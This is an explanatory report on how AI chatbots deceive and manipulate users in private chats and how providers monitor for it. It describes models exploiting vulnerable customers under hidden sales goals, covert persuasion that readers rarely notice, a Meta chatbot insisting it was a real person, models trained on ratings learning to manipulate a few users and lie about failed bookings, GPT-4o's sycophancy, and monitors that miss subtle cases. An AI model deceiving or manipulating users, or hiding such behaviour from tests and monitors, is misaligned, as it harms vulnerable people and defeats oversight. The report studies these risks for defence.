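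This gives customers more reason to be careful than the UK system does, but it helps far fewer of them. It covers phishing in which a criminal uses a fake website or app to steal someone's login details and then makes payments without permission. It doesn't cover victims who send the money themselves, so it excludes most investment fraud and the call to the clerk.

Reported scam losses in Singapore fell by about 13 percent in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million, according to the police. The framework probably explains little of that fall, because victims of most large scams there make the transfers themselves. Since July 2025, the police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of such victims if they refuse to believe they are being defrauded. This could protect a victim whom an Operation Level Up agent would fail to convince, but it also lets the police stop adults from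 spending their own money.

Neither country's compensation rules would help the companies in the New York indictment much. The UK scheme covers individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees, and excludes international payments. If the clerk's building firm has a dozen employees and the bank followed the payment instructions correctly, the firm may have to bear the loss unless its insurance covers a payment that its employee authorized.

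## How AI systems can deceive users in private conversation

Callbacks and account checks are meant to detect money going to the wrong person. They don't detect a problem when an airline's own chatbot talks a customer out of a refund, because the customer really is dealing with the airline and has agreed to the outcome.

AI can contribute to one-to-one deception in three ways. A criminal can use it against a stranger, as with AI-written phishing. A business can instruct its own chatbot to steer customers toward what the business wants. And a model can learn during training to deceive people without anyone telling it to. A criminal has to get a stranger's attention and learn something about them, but people who ask a chatbot for advice have already given it their attention, and they often describe their money, health or worries in the first message.

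A chatbot can also change someone's mind honestly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which gets around their ability to reason. Deception is one form of manipulation. The researchers consider attempted manipulation harmful even if it fails, so they measure attempts and results separately.

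### A sales goal the customer can't see

A business that puts a chatbot on its website writes a system prompt for it, a set of instructions that customers don't see. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with a sales goal in the prompt. In one test, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

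The researchers invented 540 such choices. For each one, they recorded which option a model recommended without instructions, then made the other option its goal. Any increase in recommendations for that option therefore came from the instruction. They also wrote the customers' messages in pairs, so that one customer is short of money, for example, and the other isn't. They counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept the goal. They then calculated:

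**Targeting effect = rise in exploitative replies to vulnerable customers − rise in exploitative replies to other customers**

Suppose a sales goal raises the share of exploitative replies from 2 to 22 percent for customers who are short of money, and from 2 to 12 percent for other customers. The targeting effect is 20 − 10, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting the rise among other customers removes the part of the increase unrelated to vulnerability.

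Across the nine models that anyone can download, the real effect was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. The models typically told customers short of money that the cost was a saving or an investment. They didn't single out customers who had nobody to talk to, and they exploited knowledgeable customers more often than those who knew little about the subject.

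Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the goal, and 12 exploited distress or money trouble to do it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1 percent of its replies, so compliance isn't inevitable. The test covered single replies to invented customers and didn't measure how many real people would have followed the advice. Jiang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people did follow such advice. A hidden objective in the chatbot's instructions made participants' odds of choosing the worse option five to eight times as high, and they still rated the chatbot as helpful.

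A customer could give a regulator the whole conversation, but that may not be enough to establish who was responsible. Jiang and colleagues trained software to tell exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk. It was right 83 percent of the time, where guessing would score 50 percent, and it still recognized exploitation when the prompt told the model to hide its goal. But when the goal was hidden, the software did little better than chance at telling whether the business had set a goal or the model had favored that option by itself. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies got 56 and 66 percent right. Also training the software on replies with hidden goals helped considerably, though it did worse when a prompt hid the goal in a way it hadn't seen.

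### Promotion that shoppers rarely notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested hidden promotion on 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States. Each reader chose a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Software randomly picked a fifth of the books on display to treat as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better suited to the reader than the others.

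| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

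Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself to the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them.

Persuasion was 20.5 points less effective when the models were told to hide it. To avoid notice, they held back, for instance by describing the other books more fully. They still sold many more sponsored books than a chatbot that only listed those books first. A business that promotes its products secretly therefore loses some sales but keeps much of the benefit. The researchers ran the labeled and covert versions a few weeks after the others, so comparisons between the two rounds are slightly less reliable than comparisons within one.

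A reader's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero. In the covert version, only 14.6 percent of readers noticed any bias. Those who did were right about 68 percent of the books they named, so the average score of 9.5 percent is low mainly because most readers noticed no bias.

Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. The chatbot rarely fabricated anything. A fact-checker who read the conversation might find little to correct, because a flat description of a good book can still be accurate.

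The readers had little reason to resist, since they weren't paying and no book cost more than $10. The researchers offered them $1 instead of the book, then revealed which books were sponsored and made the offer again. In the persuasion groups, between 30 and 39 percent kept the book the first time. That share fell by about five percentage points after the disclosure, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds. People might object more if a chatbot had steered them to something with higher stakes, such as a mortgage.

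### Why one disclosure worked better than another

The warning and labels in the bookshop lowered the share of readers who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, got a much stronger result. In July 2026, they had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group got no disclosure, another got a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and the rest got that label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

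The conversation moved people's opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with the instructions. The label probably had no effect because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group recognized that they were talking to an AI chatbot. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems to tell people when they are interacting with one. On this evidence, the rule will do little to protect people from persuasion by a chatbot they already know is AI.

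The bookshop warning did much less than the disclosed instructions, and random variation probably doesn't explain the difference. The persuasive chatbot added 34.4 points compared with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. Judging by the published margins of error, the warning could have removed as many as 12 or 13 of those points, little more than a third. The disclosed instructions removed half of the chatbot's effect on political opinions.

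The content of each disclosure seems a better explanation. In the bookshop, people learned that the chatbot would promote some books, and which ones. Shoppers are used to sponsored products, and a label doesn't reveal that the chatbot is also disparaging the alternatives. In the political experiment, people learned that the chatbot would argue for a fixed position and had been instructed to hide this, which gave them a reason to doubt everything it wrote. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

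The decisions also differed. A sponsored book can still be a good read, so choosing one after a warning isn't necessarily a mistake. The bookshop models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, while the political chatbot had no information about the disclosure and couldn't respond to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which chatbots had been persuasive before. They disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't tell which of these mattered most. Testing the same disclosure in a shop and a political conversation would help separate these explanations.

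Any such disclosure depends on the business telling the truth about its instructions. A company that wants to hide a sales goal is unlikely to publish it voluntarily, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### More manipulation doesn't always mean more success

In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues tested 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards with one-sided arguments. In some conversations the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In others they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

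In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the hidden goal. The extra manipulation often made no detectable difference to what people believed or did, but the explicit instructions led more people to strengthen their existing preferences about investments and more people to reverse their preferences about supplements.

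Counting manipulative replies is an unreliable way to estimate how many people a model will influence. People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have tried harder with people who were already resisting. The count also covered eight fairly conspicuous tactics and left out subtler ones, such as the flat descriptions of rival books that were associated with success in the bookshop.

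The model influenced people most on investments and least on health, so a developer can't judge the risk in one subject from a test in another. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind bases its tests of new models on this research, but cautions that behavior in a laboratory may not predict behavior elsewhere.

### How much a personal profile adds

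In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot becomes much more persuasive when it knows about the person it is talking to. Nineteen models tried to change the minds of 76,977 UK adults on political issues, and the researchers measured how far people's views moved on a 100-point scale.

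| Change to the method | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers tried three kinds of personalization, based on people's earlier opinions, the reasons they gave and, in some versions, details such as age and party. None added more than one point. Conversation added about seven or eight times as much as personalization did on average.

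But even a chatbot without a profile can tailor its replies to what someone writes. The small gain from personalization therefore shows only how much background information adds to that tailoring. Personalized comments on r/changemyview also did little better than generic ones. The sender of a phishing email has to guess what will convince the target before getting any reply, so background information may help more.

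The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The most persuasive instruction asked for facts and evidence, and GPT-4o responded with an average of more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. A business could therefore mislead its customers even if it only asked its chatbot for a well-supported argument.

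### Trusting a chatbot that collects secrets

A criminal can use personal details to steal an identity or invent a pretext, even if those details may add little to a political argument. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) had 84 adults in China discuss study, work and everyday life with chatbots that secretly tried to collect such details. The most advanced version estimated how willing and able each person was to share information, then chose a tactic based on that estimate.

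One student asked a chatbot for help managing study time. The chatbot gave sensible advice, offered to set up personal reminders and asked for a phone number, which the student supplied. Another participant refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it. Like a callback rule, the policy gave the participant a reason to refuse no matter how plausible the request seemed.

The adaptive chatbot obtained the kind of information it targeted in 73.3 percent of conversations. A simpler chatbot without the special tactics succeeded much less often, but the paper reports its rate as both 20.2 and 32.7 percent, so the size of the difference is unclear.

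Participants rated the adaptive chatbot as more trustworthy than the simpler one when it was collecting any personal information it could get, but about equally trustworthy when it was seeking a particular kind. The experiment shows that people can reveal a good deal without becoming suspicious. It can't show that people trust a manipulative chatbot more than an honest one, because both chatbots were secretly collecting information. Most participants were students, and their average age was 24, so other groups might respond differently.

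### A chatbot that insisted it was real

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters report (Horwitz, 2025), describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had suffered a stroke years earlier and had recently had bouts of confusion. He exchanged Facebook Messenger messages with "Big sis Billie", Meta's AI character, which professed romantic feelings for him. When he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, the chatbot insisted that she was, then invited him to an apartment in New York and gave an address. On the evening of March 25, 2025, he set off to catch a train, fell, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

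Meta had disclosed that Billie was AI in a notice at the top of the chat, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. "AI" stayed in small type under Billie's name, while a blue check mark, which Meta uses for authentic profiles, appeared beside the profile picture. Almost everyone in the political experiment recognized the chatbot as AI without a label, but Wongbandue needed one, and the chatbot's own messages contradicted it.

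The case doesn't fit neatly under either instructed or learned deception. Nothing in the report suggests Meta told the chatbot to lure anyone to New York. But Meta's internal rules didn't bar chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing meetings, and current and former employees said the rules reflected the company's emphasis on keeping users engaged. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role-play with children. It kept the passages allowing it with adults and declined to comment on the death.

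Wongbandue's wife suspected that someone was luring him to the city to rob him. The family hid his phone and called the police, but they didn't find the messages until the day after his fall. Until then, Meta was probably the only outside party that could have noticed what its chatbot was writing.

### Learning to exploit a few users

A model can also learn deception that its developer never wanted if training rewards it for pleasing people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model now well out of date.

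The training took place in rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other AI models, which gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then adjusted the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They tried this in four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
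| Therapy-style conversation | Wanted support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | Encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip | Wanted a ticket, but the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a decision | Was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Wanted agreement | Agree, however extreme the user's views |

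At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behavior. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward it. Even when just 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose 98 out of 100 users give a thumbs up only to sound advice, and the other two give one only to encouragement. A model that always gives sound advice gets 98 thumbs up, and one that always encourages users gets two. A model that tells the users apart and gives each the response they approve of gets all 100. Training on approval therefore favors selective manipulation, even though the manipulation earns only two more thumbs up than honest advice.

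Standard public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often missed the change. Even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behavior during training, the scores often barely moved. When only 2 percent had done so in the therapy setting, the difference from the original model disappeared. A general test is unlikely to include the kind of user who triggers the behavior. To find it, someone would have to examine the model's replies in conversations like those used in training, and outsiders usually don't have access to such conversations.

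The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training to each round did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, but it improved the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from traveling instead, for example by warning them about bad weather in New York. Users might never suspect such a warning, although they would eventually discover a missing ticket.

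The experiment shows that training can produce selective manipulation, but it doesn't show that any company's chatbot has learned it. The users were simulated, and the model received descriptions that made the exploitable ones sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real people may give less obvious signs, though the researchers report that the effect persisted when they didn't tell the model that these users were gullible. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers tested the 2 percent case only in the therapy setting.

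Other results support parts of the finding. Williams and colleagues saw a similar rise in harmful behavior in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, became substantially less honest when the share of biased feedback reached nearly 40 percent, but this was general dishonesty, and the share was much higher than 2 percent. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that models developed unwanted behavior when they competed for an audience. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that safety training could reduce or increase harmful behavior depending on the training environment, which fits the mixed results of the 2024 remedies. The evidence that a model will single out 2 percent of users still comes from simulated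 people.

### Flattery that reached users generally

In April 2025, OpenAI had trouble with a similar training signal in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained it had become fawning. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

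OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well. The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and the problem was that the model tried too hard to please them.

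The flattery took place in private conversations, but it reached so many people that one user's complaint matched what others were seeing. Selective manipulation would be harder to expose. A model that behaved badly with only 2 percent of 500 million weekly users would affect 10 million people, but they would be the ones most likely to approve of its replies. If one of them did complain, almost anyone else who tried the chatbot to check the complaint would get good advice.

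## Monitoring AI systems in private conversations

When a thief phones an accounts clerk, nobody else hears the call. Other customers cannot see a customer's chat with an airline's AI assistant either, but the chat usually passes in readable form through the computers of the provider, the company that runs the model. If someone checks these chats, a manipulative chatbot should therefore be easier to catch than a spear-phisher.

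A provider can also compare conversations. Suppose an assistant recommends vouchers to customers who are short of money and refunds to everyone else. Each customer sees only their own advice, which may seem reasonable. The provider has thousands of these chats and could count who got which advice.

Providers can investigate suspicious accounts or search for patterns across many chats. Users can also run their own monitor, which doesn't depend on the provider.

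### Investigating suspicious accounts

In July 2026, OpenAI described a network of ChatGPT accounts it had banned earlier that year. The accounts very likely belonged to a scam operation in or around Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp.

The scammers used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles, translate messages to their targets and forge passports and legal notices. Some posed as investment experts and others as police. They also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some chats mentioned detention and escape attempts, which suggests that some workers had been trafficked.

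A request to translate "good morning, did you sleep well?" is harmless by itself but looks suspicious if the same account has also asked for a forged passport and a fake trading screen. An investigator who can read an account's history therefore has much better evidence than a filter that checks one message.

OpenAI doesn't explain what WhatsApp's tip contained, but the two companies have different parts of the evidence. WhatsApp can see which accounts contact strangers, but it can't read their messages. When a scammer asks ChatGPT to write a message, OpenAI can read the request, though it usually can't see who receives the result. After banning the accounts, OpenAI passed further evidence to other companies and the authorities.

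An earlier case shows how much more of a scam an AI provider can see than the target can. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes WhatsApp groups in which about half a dozen people seemed to be discussing their investments. A newcomer saw what appeared to be several independent investors. The scammers had in fact written every part of the discussion, and OpenAI could see the whole script because they had ChatGPT translate it from Chinese in a single request.

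Judging from the scammers' messages, OpenAI thinks the Poipet network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The case is good evidence that companies can find more networks by sharing tips, but it can't show how many they miss. Banned scammers also tend to come back with changed methods. Some have told ChatGPT to remove em dashes so their messages look less like AI writing.

Potential victims also use ChatGPT to check suspicious messages. OpenAI estimates that people use it to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The company can count only the scams it recognizes, so the true ratio may be lower. Still, a target with doubts can get a second opinion in seconds without telling a colleague or relative.

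Banning accounts works when the user is deceiving other people, but if the model is deceiving the user, the provider has to look for a pattern in the model's replies.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
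2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or users.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and short description.
5. Another check removes descriptions that contain private information, and the system arranges the rest into broader categories.

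In a test on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 chats cost about $49, so at that price 100 million would cost about $49,000.

Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that no single chat would reveal. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them.

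A similar tool could look for manipulation by recording whether the customer in each airline chat mentioned money trouble and which option the assistant recommended. If the assistant recommended the voucher to 60 percent of customers who mentioned money trouble and 20 percent of the others, the provider would have a reason to investigate. The difference wouldn't prove manipulation, because customers who mentioned money trouble might have been asking about different tickets.

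Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing is wrong. The resulting groups then make problems look more common than they are. Researchers can avoid this by letting the model answer that nothing was notable.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

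In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for chats that could distort a person's beliefs, replace the person's moral judgment or take over personal decisions. A small model first removed chats that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

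| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

The severe cases mostly involved flattery and agreement rather than invented facts. Some users believed a conspiracy was watching them, and Claude told them they were right. These figures measure a harm related to deliberate deception rather than deception itself, since nothing in the study suggests that Claude was pursuing a hidden goal. A provider would find both by the same method.

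The rates also depend heavily on how accurately the model rated the chats. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but it could still have confused "moderate" with "severe". If it wrongly rated just one harmless chat in 2,000 as severe, about two thirds of the apparent cases would be mistakes. It may also have missed real cases, which would make the true rate higher. The researchers caution against treating the figures as precise.

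In a separate set of more than 500,000 chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. A provider that relies on ratings to find bad conversations could therefore miss these, and one that trains on ratings could encourage them.

Better training signals alone may not solve this. Sharma and colleagues also tested an Anthropic preference model, which scores possible replies during training and was meant to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 invented conversations, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how often replies were harmful.

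### Finding a pattern is easier than protecting each person

At Sharma and colleagues' rate, 100 million chats would include 76,000 severe cases. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other chats. It would raise about 68,000 correct alarms and 999,000 false ones, so only about 6 percent of its alarms would be correct. A large chatbot might hold 100 million chats in a day. At five minutes per alarm, checking that day's alarms would take about 89,000 hours.

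A provider can find out whether the problem exists by checking a random sample of chats. The chance that the sample contains at least one case follows the same formula as the chance that an audience produces at least one report. If the behavior occurs in 0.076 percent of chats, a sample of about 4,000 has a 95 percent chance of containing a case, and rarer behavior requires a larger sample.

| How common the behavior is | Cases in 100 million chats | Sample needed for a 95% chance of one case |
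|---|---|---|
| 0.076% of chats | 76,000 | About 4,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | About 30 million |

The same detector would flag about 43 of the 4,000 chats, about three of them correctly. Its precision is still only 6 percent, but one reviewer could read all 43 in an afternoon.

A single case shows that the behavior happens, but not how often. A sample of 100,000 chats would contain about 76 cases, enough to estimate the rate at roughly 0.06 to 0.09 percent. The provider could then change the model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Such a change protects future users without identifying them, but it does not help anyone who has already acted on bad advice.

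Protecting individuals would be easier if the provider could focus on those most at risk. Suppose half of the 76,000 severe cases occurred among the roughly 333,000 chats with severely vulnerable users, and the provider could identify those chats perfectly. About 92 percent of the same detector's alarms would then be correct. But it would miss more than half of all cases, and the provider would have to label hundreds of thousands of people a day as vulnerable, which many of them might consider a serious intrusion.

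### Recognizing manipulation in one transcript

A sample of conversations is useful only if reviewers can recognize what they are looking for. They can easily spot a chatbot telling someone that a conspiracy is real, but they will have much more trouble noticing that an assistant has left out the better of two options.

Even specialists disagree about less obvious cases. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning chatbots' replies were in single exchanges with simulated users. Two clinicians' ratings of the same exchanges had a correlation of 0.41, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly. An AI judge's ratings correlated slightly better with those of individual clinicians, at 0.49.

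General-purpose AI models also struggle to recognize sales pressure. When Jiang and colleagues asked such models whether a chatbot was using a customer's situation to promote a product, the best model averaged 62 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Software trained for the task did much better, but it missed exploitative replies more often when the customer was vulnerable. The researchers suggest that this is because sympathetic and exploitative replies can use almost the same words. An assistant might mention a customer's money trouble either to comfort them or to sell them something.

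If reviewers recognized only half of the severe cases, the provider would need to sample about 8,000 chats instead of 4,000. If the manipulation looks like ordinary good advice, no sample is large enough. A model that has learned to manipulate only 2 percent of its users, as in the experiment with simulated feedback, could be very hard to catch this way if its replies to those users seem reasonable.

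### Testing with matched users

A developer can learn more by checking what the model would have told a different person. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of messages that differed only in the sentence about the customer's situation, so any consistent difference in the replies had to come from that sentence.

A matched test, which compares how an assistant treats different kinds of customers making the same request, can reveal possible manipulation that would look innocent in a single transcript. Suppose a travel assistant warns 30 percent of anxious customers about bad weather but only 5 percent of calm customers booking the same trip. No single warning is obviously manipulative, but the weather can't explain the difference. The developer would still have to check whether the assistant was discouraging anxious people from traveling or answering a worry they had expressed.

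Matched tests don't require anyone to read real people's chats, and they let researchers try things that would be unethical with human participants. Akbulut and colleagues had AI models play participants with different levels of knowledge and resistance, so they could give the chatbot more aggressive instructions than in their human experiments.

Single replies can't show manipulation that builds over a conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore had an AI model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, including depression, mania and psychosis, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. They also simulated healthy adults who wanted the same kinds of things, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. The chatbots behaved worse with the vulnerable users, and their behavior became more concerning as the conversations went on.

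Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok, but all nine models are now out of date. The simulated users were also trying to provoke bad replies, so the results don't measure how often real users get them.

A comparison is less exact when an AI plays the user than when only one sentence is changed. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing one trait of a simulated person can alter unrelated choices. For example, changing the person's attitude to risk sometimes led the model to choose a different color of phone case. In one set of tests, such shifts occurred in 38 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model, even when the instructions stated that the person had no preference on the unrelated matter.

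A simulated anxious customer might write shorter messages or give in more easily than a calm one, and the chatbot might be responding to those differences rather than to the anxiety itself. Fixed messages avoid this problem but can't adapt to the chatbot's replies over a long conversation. A developer could use simulated users to find suspicious behavior, then test for it again with fixed conversations that differ in only one sentence.

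Matched tests can still miss a vulnerability that nobody thought to include. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues' detection software performed noticeably worse on a kind of vulnerability absent from its training data. A developer could use real conversations to find out what kinds of people and problems the tests should cover.

### When the model refuses

A model can also prevent manipulation by declining to take part, which protects the target without anyone having to monitor the chat. In a test introduced in *It’s the Thought that Counts* (2025), researchers tell a model to persuade a simulated user of a given claim and record whether it tries. They don't measure whether the persuasion would work.

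FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, applied the test to newer models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone to do something clearly harmful, such as joining in violence. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90 percent of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25 percent when set to reason at length. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had tried in 35 percent of cases.

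Newer models have since replaced all of these models, so the results are most useful as evidence of what developers can achieve. Two companies had nearly eliminated the behavior, but a third company's new flagship was worse than its old one, so a developer has to repeat the test for each new version and each reasoning setting.

It is harder for a model to refuse a request that looks ordinary. Promoting a voucher is a normal business goal, and translating an affectionate message is a normal favor. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest businesses and couples. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini was more selective. When openly told to promote the business's goal, it did so in about 31 percent of replies, but it exploited customers who were short of money less than it exploited the comparison customers. It advised one customer who was short of money not to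 pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

### A monitor on the user's side

A user could run separate software that checks the chat for manipulation, instead of relying on the provider to do it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when it detects a manipulative reply.

In one study, 150 people were asked to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies were supposed to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or favoring one brand. One group had no monitor. Two groups learned about the tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. The other two received warnings during the chat. One group could dismiss the warnings, while the other had to answer them in writing.

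| Group | Manipulative suggestions that participants followed |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written answer | 63.0% |

Only the group with dismissible warnings differed clearly from the group with no monitor. Half of the people without a monitor chose a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative, compared with 13 percent of those who got dismissible warnings. Each group had only 30 people, so the other methods may also have helped by amounts the experiment couldn't detect.

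Participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent flagged none of the scripted manipulative replies. The dismissible warnings changed what people chose without making them flag more replies or report more awareness of manipulation afterward. Noticing a tactic didn't always help people resist it. Participants most often flagged replies in which the chatbot claimed human feelings or memories, yet followed about 73 percent of the suggestions that came with such claims. A company therefore shouldn't judge a warning only by whether users can identify the manipulation.

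False alarms would be a serious problem outside the experiment. In the group with dismissible warnings, the monitor flagged about four of the 18 replies that the researchers had scripted as honest. By that standard, about a third of its warnings were false, even though more than a third of all the replies were meant to be manipulative. If only one reply in 100 were manipulative, about 96 percent of the same monitor's warnings would be false, and people would probably start ignoring them.

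The main comparison also covered only decisions that followed manipulation. It therefore can't show whether the warnings made people reject good advice too.

One large advantage of an independent monitor is that the company running it needn't profit from the chatbot's sales or from keeping users in the conversation. The software could eventually run on the user's computer, so nobody else would have to read the chat. In the experiment, however, it ran on the researchers' server, so users would have had to trust another organization with their conversations.

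### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs, debts and crimes, often because they don't want to tell another person. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82 percent of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. A person who expects the provider to search every chat for signs of distress may stop asking for help. The chats also describe relatives and colleagues who never agreed to be monitored.

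Monitoring carries these risks even when its purpose is good. Software that finds people who are easy to manipulate could also help a company sell to them. Thieves could steal the records, and a government could demand them. Users can't easily check whether a company uses the information it collects for safety for anything else.

Anthropic tries to limit the risks by separating research from enforcement. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that employees using Clio for research have no access to raw conversations. For safety investigations, according to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts and may read conversations that the system has flagged. A user who is comfortable with the research might still object to the investigations.

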